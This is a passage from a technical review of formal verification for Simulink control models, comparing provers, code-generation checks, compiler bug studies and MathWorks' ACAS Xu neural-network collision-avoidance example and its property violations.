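Twelve of the 17 requirements that QVTrace checked only partly were false, and eight of those twelve belonged to a model of two connected water tanks. For most of the unresolved tank requirements, QVTrace had found no violation in about the first 90 steps, but violations occurred at around steps 500 and 1,000, when the tanks had had time to fill. When the researchers made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together, QVTrace found all eleven violations that testing had found. Engineers can do the same, though a proof about small tanks doesn't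 automatically hold for large ones.

Testing did less well on mode logic. In a model that decides when to switch an aircraft to autopilot because the pilot is not in control, QVTrace found all six violations, taking 0.18 seconds each on average. Testing found two of the six in only one run out of 30, so an engineer who ran it once would very likely have missed both. A run took 3.6 minutes. When QVTrace could prove a requirement, the proof took 0.63 seconds on average. It therefore makes sense, as the researchers recommend, to try a prover first and then test the requirements it leaves open. Together the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements. Testing found more faults overall than QVTrace, and this result is more credible because two of the researchers worked for QRA, the company that makes QVTrace.

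### The Lockheed Martin problems

Mavridou and colleagues report that ten of these eleven models are challenge problems that Lockheed Martin published to test verification tools. Their NASA team of a control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert rewrote the requirements in FRET, exported them to CoCoSim and ran the prover Kind2 with a two-hour limit. They could formalise 69 of the 74 requirements and analyse 64. Kind2 found 23 valid and 23 invalid, and left 18 undecided.

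The table compares the two studies. Each entry gives the number of requirements that the prover proved, found false, and left open.

| Model | Nejati and colleagues, QVTrace | Mavridou and colleagues, Kind2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter for three redundant sensors | 3 / 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| Autopilot mode logic | 7 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 0 |
| Airspeed monitor | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Numerical integrator | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
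| Control-loop regulators | 0 / 9 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 4 |
| Rotation matrix | 8 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 0 |
| Drone guidance | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Allocation of control surfaces | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| Neural network | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Aircraft with autopilot | could not translate | 5 / 3 / 0, one component only |

The studies agree on the mode logic and on the models that neither prover could handle. They differ sharply on the rotation matrix, which contains sines and cosines. Mavridou and colleagues had replaced these with ranges and got the impossible cosine on this model, so at least some of their six "invalid" results there are probably false alarms. On the guidance model, QVTrace found both violations in a fraction of a second, while Kind2 reached no answer on any of the seven requirements. The teams had split and formalised the requirements differently, so the results are not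 directly comparable, but they show that "undecided" can depend heavily on the tool and on how people state the problem.

The two teams even disagreed about what one requirement meant. It says that when the pilot engages the mode that holds the aircraft's roll angle while the aircraft is tilted by more than 30 degrees, the autopilot has to set its target roll angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. Nejati and colleagues formalised this as a rule that holds at every moment. Mavridou and colleagues object that it applies only at the moment of engagement, which seems to be the natural reading.

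With their version, Kind2 found a counterexample two steps long. The roll angle is 0 at the first step and −90 degrees at the second, when the pilot engages the mode, but the target is 0 because the model uses the roll angle from the previous step. They then proved a different property, that the target equals the previous angle, although they believed that the model was wrong or incomplete. As with the power window, the final verdict of "valid" applies to the replacement property and does not reveal that the original requirement failed.

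The results for the complete aircraft show how much the size of the analysed part matters. Kind2 settled all eight requirements that concerned only the roll component, each in less than a second. It could not analyse the requirements for the whole aircraft, because some signals in that model depend on each other within a single time step. Design Verifier accepted the model but left those requirements undecided. QVTrace could analyse the model only after its users removed the wind and replaced continuous integrals with sums, so its results can't support any claim about flying in wind.

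### Design Verifier against other provers

Ishii and colleagues published a direct comparison. They wrote 28 properties, half of them true, for nine models, three of them from the Lockheed Martin set, and gave each tool an hour per property. Their own prover translates the diagram into formulas for Z3. It starts with the smallest subsystem that contains the property and allows that subsystem's inputs to take any value, so a proof there holds for the whole model. If the proof fails, the prover adds the surrounding subsystem and tries again.

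Design Verifier ran out of time on four of the 14 true properties. On two of those, it had first reported "valid under approximation" and then failed to complete an exact proof. It also stopped with errors on three properties because of nonlinear arithmetic, such as one signal multiplied by another. CoCoSim could handle only the simplest model, mostly because of blocks it didn't support. The researchers' prover, in its approximate version, did better than the other tools on 17 of the 28 properties. The researchers built that prover as an add-on to a commercial product and wrote the properties themselves, so its lead may not carry over to other models.

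In the comparison, Design Verifier proved or disproved a good share of the properties, and MathWorks' power window example involves timing. These results don't fit well with the harsher judgement of Filipovikj and colleagues, who wrote that the tool suits errors such as division by zero but not complex properties or ones that involve timing. Still, the errors and timeouts show that it has trouble with numerical models.

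### A cruise controller made of tables

Lookup tables are common in cars and aircraft, but they are especially hard for provers because each grid cell is a separate case. In *Fast Automatic Verification of Large-Scale Systems with Lookup Tables*, Arichega, Dathathri and colleagues built an adaptive cruise controller from three lookup tables. The first gives a following distance for the car's speed, the second gives an acceleration, and the third predicts the gap to the car in front a moment later. The tables have 21, 1,155 and 385 entries, so a prover that goes through every combination faces 9,338,175 cases. The property to prove was that the predicted gap is never negative.

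Design Verifier could not prove or disprove the property. The researchers suspected that the nonlinear interpolation was the cause. This is plausible, because the plane approximation MathWorks now documents is for tables with two inputs, and the third table has three. Z3 on its own had not finished after 48 hours.

The researchers' own tool, Osiris, found a counterexample in three and a half minutes. It fits a simple function to each table, then shifts one copy up and another down until the two enclose every value in the table. Anything Osiris proves about all the values between the copies also holds for the table, so this method is sound, unlike the approximation with planes. If the proof fails, Osiris searches the real table entries near the failure for a true counterexample. When the researchers relaxed the property to allow a predicted overlap of up to 1.76 metres, Osiris proved it in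 20 minutes.

In the counterexample, the cars are 3 cm apart and closing at 4 m/s, the controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the table gives a predicted overlap of 0.9 cm. The paper describes this prediction as 0.1 seconds ahead, but the cars would overlap by about 36 cm by then. An overlap of 0.9 cm fits 0.01 seconds. Either the paper contains a misprint or the table is wrong. A proof of the property would not reveal an error in the table, because the prover takes the table as given.

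### Results from the car industry

In *Verifying Auto-Generated C Code from Simulink* (2018), Berger, Katoen and colleagues used the commercial prover BTC EmbeddedPlatform to check C code generated from Simulink models of two automotive controllers, one for the driveline and one for an electronic clutch. They found 20 places where the code did not meet its requirements, and traced every one to the Simulink model. For 29 requirements, the prover could rule out violations only up to a limited number of steps.

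Open-source provers did much worse on code of this type. Westhofen, Berger and Katoen tested several in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, using code that relied heavily on floating-point numbers, and even the best covered only 20% of the requirements. These provers had done much better in the main annual competition for software verification, so a good score there is a poor guide to how a prover will do on a car controller.

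### Which models get proved

The size of a diagram is a poor predictor of how hard its requirements are to settle. In the study by Mavridou and colleagues, the sensor voter had 479 blocks, and Kind2 settled all six of its requirements in 38 seconds. The model that divides a command among an aircraft's control surfaces had only 75 blocks, but Kind2 settled none of its three requirements in two hours.

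The operations in the diagram matter more. The voter mostly compares signals and switches between them, which a solver can handle by ruling out whole groups of cases. The control-surface model inverts matrices, which involves multiplying signals by one another, and solvers have no comparably quick way to rule out cases for those multiplications. A prover can also miss a fault that takes hundreds of time steps to develop, even in simple logic such as that of the water tanks.

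Provers therefore do best with mode logic, timers, limits, sensor voting and alarms. These are worth proving because they are full of rare combinations of events that testers overlook. MCAS's repeated activation was a fault of this kind. Provers do badly with trigonometry, large tables, slow physical processes and complete aircraft, so engineers have to break such systems into components, prove what they can about each, and test the rest.

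The neural network in the Lockheed Martin set had two inputs, one output and two hidden layers, and engineers had built it from about 700 ordinary Simulink blocks. Neither Kind2 nor Design Verifier returned an answer on any of its four requirements. QVTrace was tried on two of them and stopped after 33 and 14 minutes without completing a single time step. Ishii and colleagues settled some properties of what appears to be the same network, but these were conditions on individual blocks and signals, not on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

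## From the checked model to the code that runs

Design Verifier proves properties of a diagram, but a car runs machine code. The proof carries over only if the code gives the same outputs as the diagram for every input the proof covers. If a code generator left out the throttle limit, the property "the throttle command stays between 0 and 1" would still be true of the diagram but could be false in the car. Several programs help turn the diagram into machine code, and each can introduce a difference.

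### How a diagram becomes machine code

According to *Replicability Study* (2023), code generation requires a fixed time step, so engineers set one first. Setting a data type for every signal by hand would be tedious, so Simulink then infers missing types from neighbouring blocks, working forwards and backwards along the signal lines. It infers missing sampling times in the same way. This inference can go wrong. In *SLEMI*, Chowdhury, Shrestha and colleagues (2020) replaced two blocks that never ran with a constant zero, and Simulink then gave an integer type to a nearby block that does not accept integers.

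Data types can change results a great deal. An 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 127 × 2 gives 127 in Simulink with saturation on and −2 with it off. Suppose the product is a throttle command in per cent, which the next block limits to between 0 and 100. The true product, 254, would open the throttle fully, but −2 closes it. The command stays between 0 and 100 in both cases, so a proof of that range would not reveal the fault.

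Simulink also sorts the blocks, and their order becomes the order of the lines in the program. Two programs then write the C code, as Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink*, explain. Simulink Coder writes a description of the model to an intermediate file, and the Target Language Compiler combines it with template files for the blocks and the target system. For the cruise controller without its windup cure, the core of the result might look like this:

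```
void step(void) {
    double e = set_speed - measured_speed;
    double u = 0.5 * e + 0.1 * z;
    throttle = u > 1.0 ? 1.0 : (u < 0.0 ? 0.0 : u);
    z = z + 0.025 * e;
}
```

The line that updates z must come last, because u depends on the value stored at the previous step. If the generator put it first, the unlimited throttle command would be off by 0.0025 for each 1 m/s of error. No driver would notice that, but the same mistake in the autopilot's fault timer would shift disengagement by one step.

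A C compiler then turns the program into machine instructions. Many processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, where separate instructions would round twice, so the last digits of u can depend on the compiler and the chip. Functions such as sine usually come from the compiler's library, which may not calculate them exactly as Simulink does.

### Comparing the code with the model

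Engineers usually check the generated code by running it and the model on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. In software-in-the-loop testing, Simulink wraps the generated C in a block and runs it on the engineer's computer. In processor-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the type of processor the product will use, so the test also covers that processor's compiler and libraries. MathWorks' *Test Model Equivalence* calls these back-to-back tests.

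Rounding makes exact equality too strict, so engineers have to choose a tolerance. Jiang and colleagues used 0.1%, following Simulink's documentation. If z is 1.69, its value on a level road, a test with a speed error of 1 m/s would catch the misplaced line in the cruise controller, because the throttle would be off by about 0.4%. The same test with an error of 0.05 m/s would miss it. Back-to-back tests also cover only some of the inputs, so a proof about the model followed by tests of the code gives less assurance than the proof seems to offer.

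Engineers can also inspect the code and match each line to a block. Optimisation makes this harder. A generator could store w = 0.1 × z instead of z, which saves a multiplication at each step:

```
u = 0.5 * e + w;
w = w + 0.0025 * e;
```

The throttle commands are the same apart from rounding, but z no longer exists, so the property that z never exceeds 10 has to be rewritten to say that w never exceeds 1. The slides *Automatic Software Verification for High Confidence Cyber Physical Systems* propose an automatic comparison of code and model that allows for such changes. The method applies to linear controllers, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs and stored values. The cruise controller is linear except for its throttle limit.

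Static analysis examines the C code without running it. According to MathWorks, its tool Polyspace can prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it. Some of these faults, such as a wrong array index, may have no counterpart in the diagram. But the analysis does not compare the code with the diagram, so if the generator wrote 0.05 instead of 0.5, Polyspace would not flag the error.

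Another option is to prove the requirements directly on the generated C code, as Berger, Katoen and colleagues did for two automotive controllers. The proof then no longer relies on the code generator being correct, though it still relies on the C compiler and the processor.

### Faults found in Simulink's tools

MathWorks warns users that generated code might contain bugs that a compiler does not detect, and it publishes the critical ones it knows about. Its *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease* includes one in which Delay blocks "might generate incorrect code" if the engineer specified only part of the blocks' initial condition.

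Outside researchers have looked for more faults with differential testing, which runs the same model in two ways that should give the same result. For example, Simulink can simulate a model block by block or generate code for it to speed up the simulation. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Researchers don't need to know the right answer in advance, which is useful because MathWorks publishes no complete formal definition of what a Simulink diagram means.

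The first such tool, CyFuzz, connected random blocks and used Simulink's error messages to repair the model until it ran. It found no new bugs, perhaps because its models were small and simple. *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues, 2018) presents SLforge, an improved tool that takes rules about valid models from MathWorks' documentation. In one experiment, 90% of its models were valid, and they had 2,152 blocks on average.

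SLEMI instead takes a working model and makes changes that should not affect the output. For example, when a condition is false, the blocks on its branch do not run, and the idle branch passes on a default value such as 0, so deleting one of those blocks should change nothing. SLEMI made three or four such variants in about 20 seconds, while SLforge took about 470 seconds to build one new model. *Detecting Simulink Compiler Bugs via Controllable Zombie Blocks Mutation* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents COMBAT, which adds idle branches of its own and fills them with blocks.

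| Tool | Simulink release | Testing effort | Valid or confirmed bugs | New to MathWorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLforge | R2015a to R2017a | about 5 months | 10 | 8 |
| SLEMI | R2017a and R2018a | under 200 processor hours in the main comparison | 9 | 6 |
| COMBAT | R2021b | 5 months | 16 | 11 |
| MOPART | R2022a | 2 weeks | 11 | not reported |

Most of the bugs that SLforge and SLEMI found are less alarming than one might expect from the totals. Eight of SLEMI's nine appeared when Simulink compiled the model, usually as an unexpected error message. Such an error wastes an engineer's time but doesn't put a wrong command into a car. In the ninth, the Unary Minus block, which changes the sign of a number, silently gave different outputs in two simulation modes for very small inputs. MathWorks fixed it in R2019a. SLEMI's tests did not cover embedded code generation.

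Jiang and colleagues' tool, MOPART, tests the code generated from a Simulink model. It groups some of the model's blocks into a subsystem, which should affect only how the code is organised, and compares the code's outputs before and after the change. In two weeks it found 102 differences, while ordinary software-in-the-loop comparison on random models found 60. After removing duplicates, the researchers reported 11 bugs that MathWorks confirmed.

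One of these bugs produced the wrong sine for an input of about 1.74 × 10^17. If that input were time in seconds, the bug would take 5.5 billion years to appear. Two others seem more relevant to a real controller. In one, nested subsystems made the code lose the data passing through a Unary Minus block. In the other, a block that tracks the highest and lowest values so far mishandled NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 ÷ 0). The models were random, with 100 blocks, so the results don't indicate how often such bugs affect models that engineers draw. Berger and colleagues' study of automotive code found 20 requirement violations, all of which came from the Simulink model rather than the code generator.

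The prover's results can also differ from the simulator's. Ishii and colleagues built 2,168 small test models from ten basic block types and compared Design Verifier with Simulink and with their own prover. With exact inputs, the R2025b version of Design Verifier matched Simulink's results in 96% of cases. In nearly all the other cases, it reported that it doesn't support infinite numbers, which arise when a result exceeds the largest number the computer can store.

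When the researchers then replaced some of the exact inputs with ranges, Design Verifier declared 101 properties valid even though an overflow to infinity violated them. These false proofs occurred before any code was generated. The older R2020b version made this mistake only 57 times, but it had reached no conclusion on many of the other cases. The researchers judged the results against their own prover, which they had repeatedly corrected to match the simulator. Few controllers work with numbers near 10^308, although dividing by a value very close to zero can produce them.

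### A compiler with a proof

Testing can find faults in a code generator but can't show that none remain. The compiler Vélus, from researchers at Inria and the École normale supérieure in France, comes with a mathematical proof that it translates programs correctly. Its source language is Lustre, in which engineers write a block diagram as equations. The cruise controller's integrator takes one line:

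```
z = 0.0 fby (z + 0.025 * e);
```

"fby" means "followed by". The value of z is 0 at the first step, and at every later step it is the bracketed expression's value from the step before.

Vélus translates these equations in stages, which *The CoCompiler* (2025) and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describe:

1. It rewrites the equations in a simpler form.
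2. It replaces endless sequences of values with stored states and rules for changing them.
3. It gives each component its own memory, a "reset" operation that initialises it and a "step" operation that computes the next instant.
4. It translates the result into a simple form of C.
5. CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, turns this into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions.

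Each language along the way has an exact definition in the proof assistant Coq, and each translation has a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre* combines these proofs into a theorem that running the assembly code repeatedly produces the outputs that the equations define. The theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, as long as the equations define a result, which they don't after a division by zero. Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet later added state machines, switched blocks and resets, which engineers use for mode logic, and proved the theorem again for the extended language.

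The theorem covers the values that the code computes, not how long it takes, so it does not guarantee that a step finishes within 25 milliseconds. It also does not cover the processor or the code that reads the sensors and starts each step. According to its documentation, the optional program that Vélus generates for trying out a controller is not formally verified either. If the engineer chose the wrong gain, the assembly code will still use it.

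Simulink users can't use Vélus directly, because someone would first have to translate the diagram into Lustre, and the theorem doesn't cover that translation. Proving a similar theorem for Simulink's own code generator would first require a precise definition of every block, including cases such as integer overflow. Ishii and colleagues give such definitions for ten block types, with some features left out.

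Proving a compiler correct also takes a lot of work. Copilot, a language for writing run-time monitors, has a core very similar to Lustre, but *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* concludes that even adapting Vélus to Copilot would require considerable resources. The paper instead presents a verifier that automatically checks each program the Copilot compiler produces. The compiler then needs no proof, but the check must be repeated for every new program. Industry more often relies on tool qualification, which requires evidence about how a tool was developed and tested but no proof that the tool is correct. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) gives the example of Scade, a language similar to Lustre whose compiler is qualified for use in aircraft and nuclear power plants.

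### Code for a neural network

A ReLU network is easy to turn into code. A layer with 50 inputs and 50 units needs only a few lines of C:

```
for (i = 0; i < 50; i++) {
    float s = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 50; j++) s += W[i][j] * x[j];
    y[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
}
```

The layer has no modes and stores nothing between steps. Its weights are data, so retraining the network changes W and b but not the program. MathWorks' *Deep Learning with Simulink* describes network layer blocks, which support code generation.

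Back-to-back tests suit this code well. If a generator swapped the rows and columns of W, nearly every output would change, and a single test would probably reveal the error. Engineers can therefore check a learned controller's code much as they check an ordinary controller's, and this part of model-based design carries over to networks better than any other. Line coverage is not a reliable measure of how thorough the tests are, though, because one test runs every line in these loops.

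It is harder to establish that the network in the product is still the one the engineers trained. The two can differ as soon as the engineers export the network to Simulink. According to MathWorks' *List of Deep Learning Layer Blocks and Subsystems*, a block that averages neighbouring values cannot fill gaps at the edge with the mean, so it gives a warning and fills them with 0. If a window contains two values of 6 and one gap, the average is 6 in the trained network and 4 in the exported one.

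Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, makes a larger change. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in 8 bits. The available values are then about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 50 inputs between 0 and 1, these errors can total as much as 0.2. They usually cancel in part, and the total is probably around 0.02, so tests may not reveal a problem, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Engineers who have proved that the trained network's command stays below 0.9 would need to show that rounding cannot push it to 0.9, or repeat the proof with the rounded weights.

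Whole-number arithmetic can also overflow. The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit input can be as large as 16,129, and the sum of three such products exceeds 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit total can hold. The code therefore needs a total wider than 16 bits.

Outputs can still differ when the weights are identical, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast matrix libraries often add numbers in groups, and the grouping varies between processors. This hardly affects a throttle command, but if a network picks the highest of several scores and two are nearly equal, it can change the decision. Rounding errors this small can also invalidate some proofs about networks. CompCert keeps additions in the program's order, so a proved compiler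 would remove this difference, though not the effects of quantisation.

Libraries can also differ in how they calculate functions such as tanh, which some networks use instead of ReLU. Even ReLU implementations can differ in how they handle NaN. The C code above uses "s > 0 ? s : 0", which turns NaN into 0 because any comparison with NaN is false, whereas "s < 0 ? 0 : s" passes NaN on. The two versions agree on all ordinary numbers, so back-to-back tests will not tell them apart unless the inputs include NaN. If a failed sensor sends NaN, the first version hides the failure and the controller keeps issuing plausible-looking commands.

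## Putting a neural network into the diagram: the ACAS Xu aircraft example

MathWorks' *exportNetworkToSimulink* describes a function that converts a trained network into a Simulink block diagram, with a block for each layer. The weighted sums and the ReLU operations get separate blocks. If the function has no block for a layer, it leaves a placeholder for the engineer to fill in. MathWorks recommends these blocks for networks with few weights that will run on embedded hardware.

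Engineers can connect such a network to other blocks, simulate it and generate code from it, but they can't trace each of its blocks to a requirement, as they could with the autopilot's fault timer. A network has a third ReLU block only because someone chose that number of layers, and adding or removing a layer wouldn't change any requirement.

With its R2026a release, MathWorks published a worked example that takes a set of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance through requirements, proof and simulation. The example has only a few illustrative requirements, far fewer than a real project would have, but it follows model-based design closely enough to show which steps of that process work on a neural network.

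### From 2 GB of tables to 3 MB of networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). The original design looks up its advisories in tables. These take up about 2 GB, while the 45 small neural networks that can replace them take up about 3 MB, according to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype, so faults in them are not evidence about the finished system.

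Each network has five inputs, which MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists with their ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −180° to 180° |
| The aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
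| The intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Two more values, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The advisory has five possible values and the time has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds, so there are 5 × 9 = 45 networks.

Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and produces a score for each advisory. It contains 13,305 weights and constants, so all 45 networks contain about 600,000. At four bytes per number, that is 2.4 MB, roughly 1/800 the size of the tables. The networks therefore have to approximate the tables rather than store every entry.

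In the original networks, the lowest score marks the chosen advisory. MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score marks it instead, because some of its functions use this convention.

### What the requirements link to

MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides the requirements on the networks into three about their architecture and 186 about their behaviour. The links look like this:

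| Requirement | What it links to |
|---|---|
| One network for each of the 45 combinations | Line 21 of the function that imports the networks |
| Five inputs per network | Line 111 of the same function |
| Five outputs per network | Line 105 of the same function |
| 186 requirements on behaviour | Written justifications |

The architectural links work as they do for an ordinary controller. A reviewer can look at line 105, see the number 5, and work out what would go wrong if it were 4. A unit test checks the number of outputs for every network.

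MathWorks marks all 186 behavioural requirements as implemented "by justification", because no line of code or block makes a network advise a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Its justification is that the networks are deep and large enough to satisfy the requirements. This is very weak, because it is equally true of a network of the same size with random weights. If MathWorks had forgotten to multiply the last layer by −1, its software would have picked the worst advisory every time, and all 186 justifications would still have applied.

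MathWorks' *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink* claims that the layer blocks provide "full requirements traceability down to the elementary operations" of the network and to the generated code. This is true in the limited sense that an engineer can trace a requirement to a layer, to a multiplication in that layer, and to a line of C. But a reviewer can't tell from this path why a weight is 0.31 and not 0.29, or whether the network meets the requirement.

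MathWorks tracks separately whether each requirement has been verified, and this status is much stronger evidence because it depends on proofs. It can still go out of date, because the tests of behaviour read the proof results from a saved file instead of repeating the proofs. The exported diagram refers to the network, so retraining the network changes the weights in the diagram without a new export. An engineer who retrains a network and reruns only the tests will therefore get the old network's proof results, while the diagram and its links look the same. The safety analysis of MCAS went out of date in much the same way. A project could guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the weights with each proof and having the tests compare it with the current network's fingerprint.

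### The 47 violations

The behavioural requirements come from ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017. VNN-COMP, a competition for network provers, uses the same networks and properties as a benchmark. In MathWorks' version, properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 requirements. MathWorks' prover divides each input region into ever smaller boxes. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reports that it proved 137 requirements, found violations of 47 and ran out of time on two. The search for counterexamples is partly random, so another run could give slightly different numbers.

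| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is no worse than a fixed threshold | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 45 | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| 3. If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
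| 4. If the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. In a given region, the network always gives one particular advisory | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

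MathWorks checked property 6 with a second prover, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reports the same result.

One of the counterexamples to property 2 comes from the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and one second of remaining vertical separation. The intruder is 55,950 feet (17 km) away, about 7 degrees to the left, and moving at 41 feet per second, roughly the speed of a car in town. The aircraft itself is flying at 1,185 feet per second. The network gives these scores:

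| Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0180 | −0.7554 | −0.7284 | −1.0127 | −0.6766 |

The network advises the action with the highest score, which here is a strong right turn. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,700 feet apart. The system counts anything under 500 feet as a near collision, so the turn seems unnecessary. "Clear of conflict" is last by only 0.0053. If its score were 0.006 higher, this input would satisfy property 2, but the network would still advise the same turn, which is the most obvious fault in this output.

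Katz and colleagues had also found that property 2 failed, on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, and reported that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior". The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. This can't explain the counterexample above, where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues had left out the nine networks for that previous advisory. MathWorks included them, as the competition did, and they account for five of its 39 violations of property 2.

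MathWorks ran out of time on two networks, both among the original 36, and found violations in the other 34. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 and proved that the remaining one satisfies the property. If both sets of results are right, one of the two networks on which MathWorks ran out of time satisfies the property and the other violates it.

The same three networks fail properties 3 and 4, and they are the three that Katz and colleagues excluded. These networks are for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and 60, 80 or 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The property definitions don't include a reason for the exclusion, but the geometry suggests one. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in less than a second. They will remain vertically separated for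 at least another minute, so there is no danger and "clear of conflict" is a sensible advisory. In property 4, the aircraft catches up with the intruder in at most nine seconds, also well within the minute.

These six violations are therefore most likely faults in the specification. Once extended to all 45 networks, the properties forbid a reasonable advisory in a safe situation. Property 4 may also have changed, because MathWorks lists an intruder speed of 0 to 400 feet per second and Katz and colleagues list 700 to 800. This could be a misprint in MathWorks' table, but a project that relied on the property would have to check.

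The violation of property 8 is a real fault. Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and planned to fix it by retraining. The benchmark still uses the old network, so MathWorks found the property violated again. Katz and colleagues ran out of time checking property 7, but MathWorks has now found a violation. This is probably a fault too, because a strong turn makes little sense with 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost, though neither source gives the table's advisory for that case.

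So only one of the 47 violations is a confirmed fault in a network. Another 34 are of a kind that Katz and colleagues accepted, six probably come from the specification, and the remaining six (five of property 2 and one of property 7) still need an explanation. MathWorks' test report lists all 47 as failed tests, and MathWorks describes some failures as expected. A real project should not leave them like that, because engineers used to dozens of failed tests could easily overlook a new one. It would have to rewrite property 2 to allow acceptable behaviour and restore the original scope of properties 3 and 4.

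### Nine simulated encounters

The 186 properties concern only single advisories, so to examine whether the aircraft collide, MathWorks puts the networks into a Simulink model. The model also contains both aircraft, a subsystem that converts their positions into network inputs, and a monitor that rejects advisories given outside the networks' intended conditions. A simple physics model moves the aircraft at constant speed, and the simulation advances in 0.2-second steps.

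The requirement is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* tests it in nine encounters, such as an intruder crossing from the left or catching up from behind. In each, the aircraft would collide after 100 seconds if neither turned. All nine tests pass. When the intruder crosses from the left, the aircraft stay at least 6,000 feet apart.

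Nine tests are a small number and do not amount to a proof. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they still considered insufficient to show that the networks have no faults. A proof would have to cover the combined behavior of the networks and both aircraft from every possible starting position.

But the nine tests do cover the requirement as MathWorks wrote it, because it names only these nine starting positions. A collision with an intruder that started one degree further to the left would not violate any requirement on the list, so the requirement falls short as much as the testing does.

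MathWorks links this requirement to the whole ACAS Xu subsystem, which contains all 45 networks. If one of the tests failed, the link would direct the engineer to about 600,000 parameters. The simulation log would help more, since it records which network gave which advisory at each step, but it wouldn't show which weights to change. Engineers usually fix such a failure by retraining the network, which can change its behaviour in the other encounters.

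### Limits in the diagram and limits learned in training

One useful requirement that would be easy to trace in ACAS Xu is that the aircraft should never turn faster than 3 degrees per second in response to an advisory. The networks only choose among five advisories, and an ordinary part of the diagram converts the choice into a steering command. The limit therefore holds whatever the networks' weights are, and a reviewer can check it by reading the five turn rates in that part of the diagram.

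Many learned controllers output a throttle setting or a motor current directly, so something has to keep that value within bounds. In the cruise controller, a saturation block does this. Engineers can also try to teach a network the limit by lowering its training score whenever its output goes over. This makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it leaves nothing in the finished diagram to link the requirement to.

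Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, looked for such differences in 62 publicly available Simulink models. Half had traditional controllers, and half had controllers based on neural networks or fuzzy logic, which applies rules that can be partly true. They separated each controller from its plant and sorted all the controller's blocks into ten categories. One category contains saturation blocks, rate limiters, dead zones and similar blocks. 32.3% of the traditional controllers had at least one block in this category, compared with 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. They conclude that safety limits have moved from the diagram into training, and that this breaks traceability.

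Their breakdown by type of controller makes this conclusion look less secure. The counts here follow from the percentages they report:

| Type of controller | Models | Models with a limiting block |
|---|---|---|
| PID (reacts to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change) | 11 | 8 |
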